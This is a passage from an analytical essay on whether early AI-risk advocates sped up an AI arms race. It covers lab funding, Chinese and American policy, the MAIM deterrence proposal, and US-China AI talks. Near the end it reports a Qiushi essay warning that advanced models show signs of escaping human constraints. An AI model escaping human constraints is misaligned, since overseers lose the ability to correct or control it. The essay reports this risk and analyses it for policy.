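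The usual reply to Landau-Taylor is that commercial progress would have drawn the money anyway. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students at Toronto won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network. Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind then bid for their tiny company, which Google bought for $44 million. Facebook opened an AI laboratory in 2013. In his email to OpenAI's founders, Musk treated Google's and Facebook's spending as a given that he had to respond to.

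OpenAI needed more money than donors who feared extinction could have given. As a nonprofit, it raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors, but Musk had warned that the work "needs billions per year immediately or forget it". Microsoft, which had a cloud business that stood to gain from AI, put in $1 billion in 2019, after OpenAI had shown a language model that could write passable news stories. It committed far more after the release of ChatGPT.

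Funding for image recognition would not necessarily have led to funding for general AI. If general AI was as heretical an idea in 2015 as Altman says, somebody had to believe in it before there were results to persuade an ordinary investor. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, yet OpenAI released ChatGPT and Google then hurried to catch up. The advocates probably changed who built these systems and made the competition start earlier, though nobody can say whether by one year or by ten.

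Another defence is that the acceleration happened but was worthwhile. If large companies were going to build powerful AI anyway, it may be better for several of the leading laboratories to have founders who have thought about the control problem than for all of them to treat it as a joke. But each of these founders also had a reason to distrust the previous one. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, and the Amodeis left OpenAI to start a competitor. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, more teams usually mean more danger, whatever the founders intended.

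Some early advocates may have hoped to prevent a race by not describing AI as a weapon. But the first race began among people who already agreed with them about misalignment, when nobody was yet selling the technology to an army.

### States that were already competing

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a leading world centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than a trillion yuan. The plan called AI a new focus of international competition and encouraged civilian and military researchers to share their work. It also called for laws and ethical standards to keep AI safe and controllable.

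In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told Paul Mozur of The New York Times that the match had made a deep impression on Chinese politicians. One can therefore link the Singularity Institute's events to the Chinese plan through Thiel's investment in DeepMind and AlphaGo's public victory. That chain of events involved no description of AI as a weapon, and it was only one of several possible influences on the plan. The Obama administration had published its own AI strategy in October 2016, Chinese internet companies were investing heavily, and the Chinese government was already making similar plans for other industries.

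Six weeks after the Chinese plan appeared, Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. He was stating very plainly the belief that the early advocates feared. But that belief could start a race only among countries that had the means to compete. Russia did not become a leading developer of AI, because it lacked the chips, the money and many of the researchers.

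In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, citing China's military modernisation. The public campaign about extinction and the popularity of ChatGPT both came later, so neither can explain the decision. It is harder to tell whether the advocates' ideas influenced officials privately. Landau-Taylor notes that Jason Matheny, who once researched existential risk at the Oxford institute, rose through the American security establishment and now runs RAND. Matheny worked on technology and national security in the White House until a few months before the controls. This places someone with these ideas near the decision but doesn't show what he argued, and officials worried about Chinese missiles could have recognised the importance of chips without the advocates' help.

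What happened in Britain was closer to a fair test of the other claim, that it is safe to stress misalignment. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rishi Sunak's government responded by holding a summit at Bletchley Park that November, where the United States, China and more than two dozen other governments signed a declaration that mentioned catastrophic harm and problems of control. Britain also set up a state institute to test advanced models, and it did not launch a secret programme to build superhuman AI.

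Britain had little chance of winning a race against American companies, so it gave up little by showing restraint. The advocates' message also changed after it reached ministers. In February 2025 a new government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and gave more prominence to crime and national security. Officials did not need anyone to describe AI as a weapon before treating it as a security matter.

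### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The clearest case of describing AI as a weapon and then calling for a race came in November 2024. The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to study how trade with China affects American security, asked Congress, as its top recommendation of the year, to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to get AGI first. It also wanted long-term contracts for AI companies and data centres, and the highest priority for the programme in the defence supply system. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI.

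Five months earlier, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI, had published a long essay called *Situational Awareness*. He argued that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and he expected the American government to take charge of developing it by 2027 or 2028. He came from the circles that had worried about misalignment for twenty years, and he was making the kind of argument that Tomasik's friend had wanted people to keep quiet about. Many people in Washington read the essay. But the commission exists to look for threats from China, and ChatGPT had been on the market for two years. Even if every commissioner read the essay, they may have taken from it only a vivid way to express what they were already inclined to recommend.

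In November 2025 President Trump signed an order for a "Genesis Mission" and compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's. But he asked the national laboratories to use AI for scientific research, and companies continued to build the leading American systems.

In January 2025, Landau-Taylor predicted that if advocates persuaded the United States government that AI was the key to the future, it would drive AI research for military purposes rather than regulate it to a halt. He argued that the government had done this with every powerful technology for a hundred years. He expected the same researchers to move into military laboratories and keep talking about safety there. So far, officials have wanted the technology more than they have wanted to stop it, as he predicted, but he has been wrong, or early, in expecting military laboratories to build it.

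### Choosing the security framing on purpose

Some people who fear extinction from AI now deliberately describe it as a weapon. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that treating AI as a national security issue is the most effective way to address the problem. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 one-sentence statement on extinction. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They saw no more reason for reticence because, they wrote, governments already see AI as a means to military dominance, and neither voluntary pauses by companies nor attempts to keep governments out can change this.

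They distinguished between two degrees of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could, for example, cripple a rival's power grid by cyberattack, but the rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could prevent that retaliation too, perhaps by locating every submarine and mobile launcher or by building an effective missile defence. Like Shulman and Armstrong, they expected superintelligence to lead to such weapons by speeding up military research as a whole.

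Hendrycks and colleagues called their proposed mechanism Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one country tries to build superintelligence, it will endanger every other country if it loses control of the system and can dictate terms to them if it keeps control. Its rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project, by spoiling a training run through a cyberattack or, in the extreme case, by bombing a data centre. Expecting this, the leading country will not make the attempt. To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommended clear warnings about what would bring retaliation, data centres far from cities, and enough openness for each side to see what the other is doing.

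The argument is ingenious because it doesn't require agreement about misalignment. An official who thinks loss of control is science fiction still has to fear a rival's sabotage. Karnofsky wanted officials to understand the technical danger because he doubted that anything else would slow them down. Hendrycks and colleagues offered a deterrent that also works on people who never understand that danger.

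The strategy could fail if rivals don't notice the bid in time, and noticing is difficult if the decisive step is a better algorithm running on ordinary servers. A country that expects sabotage may also bury its data centres or hurry to finish before the attack. Under the same strategy, governments would adopt AI-enabled weapons and build their own chip factories, so an ambitious minister could do that and ignore the rest.

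Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that leaders in an AI race might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control, and recalled the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red." By their account, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere; a 10% risk is more than 30,000 times as large.

They also criticized the commission's proposal. They argued that a compound in the American desert would be visible to satellites and open to attack, that a large share of its best researchers would have to be Chinese nationals, and that China would not wait while the United States built the means to dominate it. Within about four months, two groups with nearly the same belief about AI's military value had given the government conflicting advice, one telling it to race and the other warning that racing would invite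 an attack. Describing AI as a weapon evidently does not determine what a government will do, but it does make racing and sabotage options a government might consider. A warning only about misalignment might not have led a minister to consider either.

### Racing as an argument against rules

Companies and politicians have also used the AI race to oppose safety rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, used the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying belief that a country must give up oversight to stay ahead and that doing so will make it safer. OpenAI warned the American government about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google wrote that policy would determine the outcome of a global competition. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vance said that too much regulation could kill the industry, and he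 warned in the same speech that authoritarian governments had used AI to strengthen their armies and intelligence services.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state laws that regulate AI, and supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose to China. The Senate removed the ban by a vote of 99 to 1. These warnings therefore had influence but did not always persuade Congress, even though it was worried about China.

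Abiri's main reply to the belief is that leads in AI do not last. The performance gap between the best American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, and he sees no sense in permanently giving up safety for an advantage that disappears within a year. This argument is persuasive about ordinary competition, but it will not persuade someone who expects an intelligence explosion and therefore thinks a lead of a few months at the right moment could decide everything. The intelligence explosion was the early advocates' central idea, and it is also the best answer that supporters of an AI race have to Abiri, although few of the advocates wanted it used that way.

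The advocates are not to blame for all of the rhetoric. Technology companies argued that regulation would harm innovation long before they mentioned AGI, and American politicians also worried about Chinese phones and electric cars. OpenAI had a commercial reason to dislike state laws whether or not there was a race. When a company has both a commercial interest in a policy and a stated fear that supports it, its lobbying letters cannot show which one motivated it.

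### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Musk's xAI. By February 2026 the Pentagon was in open conflict with Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, barred the military from using the company's model Claude for domestic mass surveillance or for weapons that fire without human involvement. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, refused to accept a supplier's limits on lawful uses and declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued, and OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon.

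In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised claims about language models, argued that people who warned of imminent AGI had given the companies free publicity and helped convince the White House that the models were critical to the nation's survival. He quoted the writer Casey Mock, who said that such claims "whet Hegseth's appetite" and that nobody had considered what this government would do with a technology it had been told was the hinge of history. Marcus himself was more cautious, writing that Hegseth was so aggressive perhaps "in part because of the hype".

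Neither of them offered evidence about what Hegseth had read or heard. The quarrel was also about uses that don't require superintelligence. An army can want software that sifts intelligence or steers drones because it works, and the Pentagon had been paying for Claude for months. Marcus thought that the models were unreliable and that the loudest advocates had oversold them. That judgement has become harder to defend as the models have improved. The more useful they are, the less hype is needed to explain why a defence secretary wants them without conditions.

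If words did shape Hegseth's view, many of them came from people selling AI. Amodei proposed in a 2024 essay that democracies should use powerful AI to achieve military superiority over their adversaries. Concern about misalignment had also helped lead him to leave OpenAI and start his own company, so an official who listened to him was probably hearing an advocate, a supplier and a patriot at once. Marcus's argument is strongest against people who both warn about AI and sell it, and much weaker against Yudkowsky, who had nothing to sell to the Pentagon and wanted nobody to build powerful AI.

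### Washington and Beijing begin to talk

The United States and China, the two strongest competitors in AI, also began to negotiate. Under President Biden, they held one round of talks in Geneva in May 2024 and agreed that November that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to open a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

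The first talks took place in September. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) observed that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time. After Xi's visit to Washington that month, the White House announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

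The White House said that the United States and China had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* sets the official statements side by side, but the Chinese version uses "AI" throughout to describe the dialogue and the channel.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The United States had tightened restrictions on AI chip exports to China just before the meeting. Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump gave no details, while China said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in every military decision made with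 AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included that commitment.

A government can hold talks with a rival to reduce a shared danger, to spy on it or to slow it down, and the announcement will look much the same in each case, so the talks between the United States and China do not prove that the warnings worked. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) did list the risks of increasingly powerful models as one topic, with the tensions of competition as the other. But former American officials told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted to talk because it was afraid of losing its lead,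 and that they pointed to the AI partnerships China had just formed with 28 countries.

The talks have not slowed anything yet either. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and the world's stock of nuclear warheads kept growing until the 1980s. Still, the hotline was worth having, and a channel for AI incidents might be too. Two of the commitments that American and Chinese leaders have reportedly made, on nuclear launches and on military decisions, treat AI as something that armies use. This suggests that talk of AI as a weapon does not only make governments race.

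### An intelligence explosion in the Party's journal

In the same month as the Shenzhen meeting, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, Qiushi, published an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI. The essay warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

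The early advocates had kept Good's 1965 idea alive when hardly anybody else wanted it. It had now reached officials in one of the two countries best able to act on it, as a warning about loss of control. This is good evidence against the view that governments take in only the claim that AI is powerful. It is weaker evidence about what they will do. An essay in a Party journal can prepare officials for a new policy, but it can also support China's case for a larger role in writing international rules, and the Chinese government was still pressing its companies to catch up.

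The essay also pointed to the behaviour of existing models, which no writer could have done in 2008. By 2026 an official in Beijing or Washington could watch AI systems at work, read about their failures and count a rival's data centres, and so already had reasons to race and to be afraid before any warning arrived. Officials in the early advocates' time had only the argument. The events of the 2020s therefore cannot show what those officials would have done if someone had told them in 2008 that AI was the decisive weapon.
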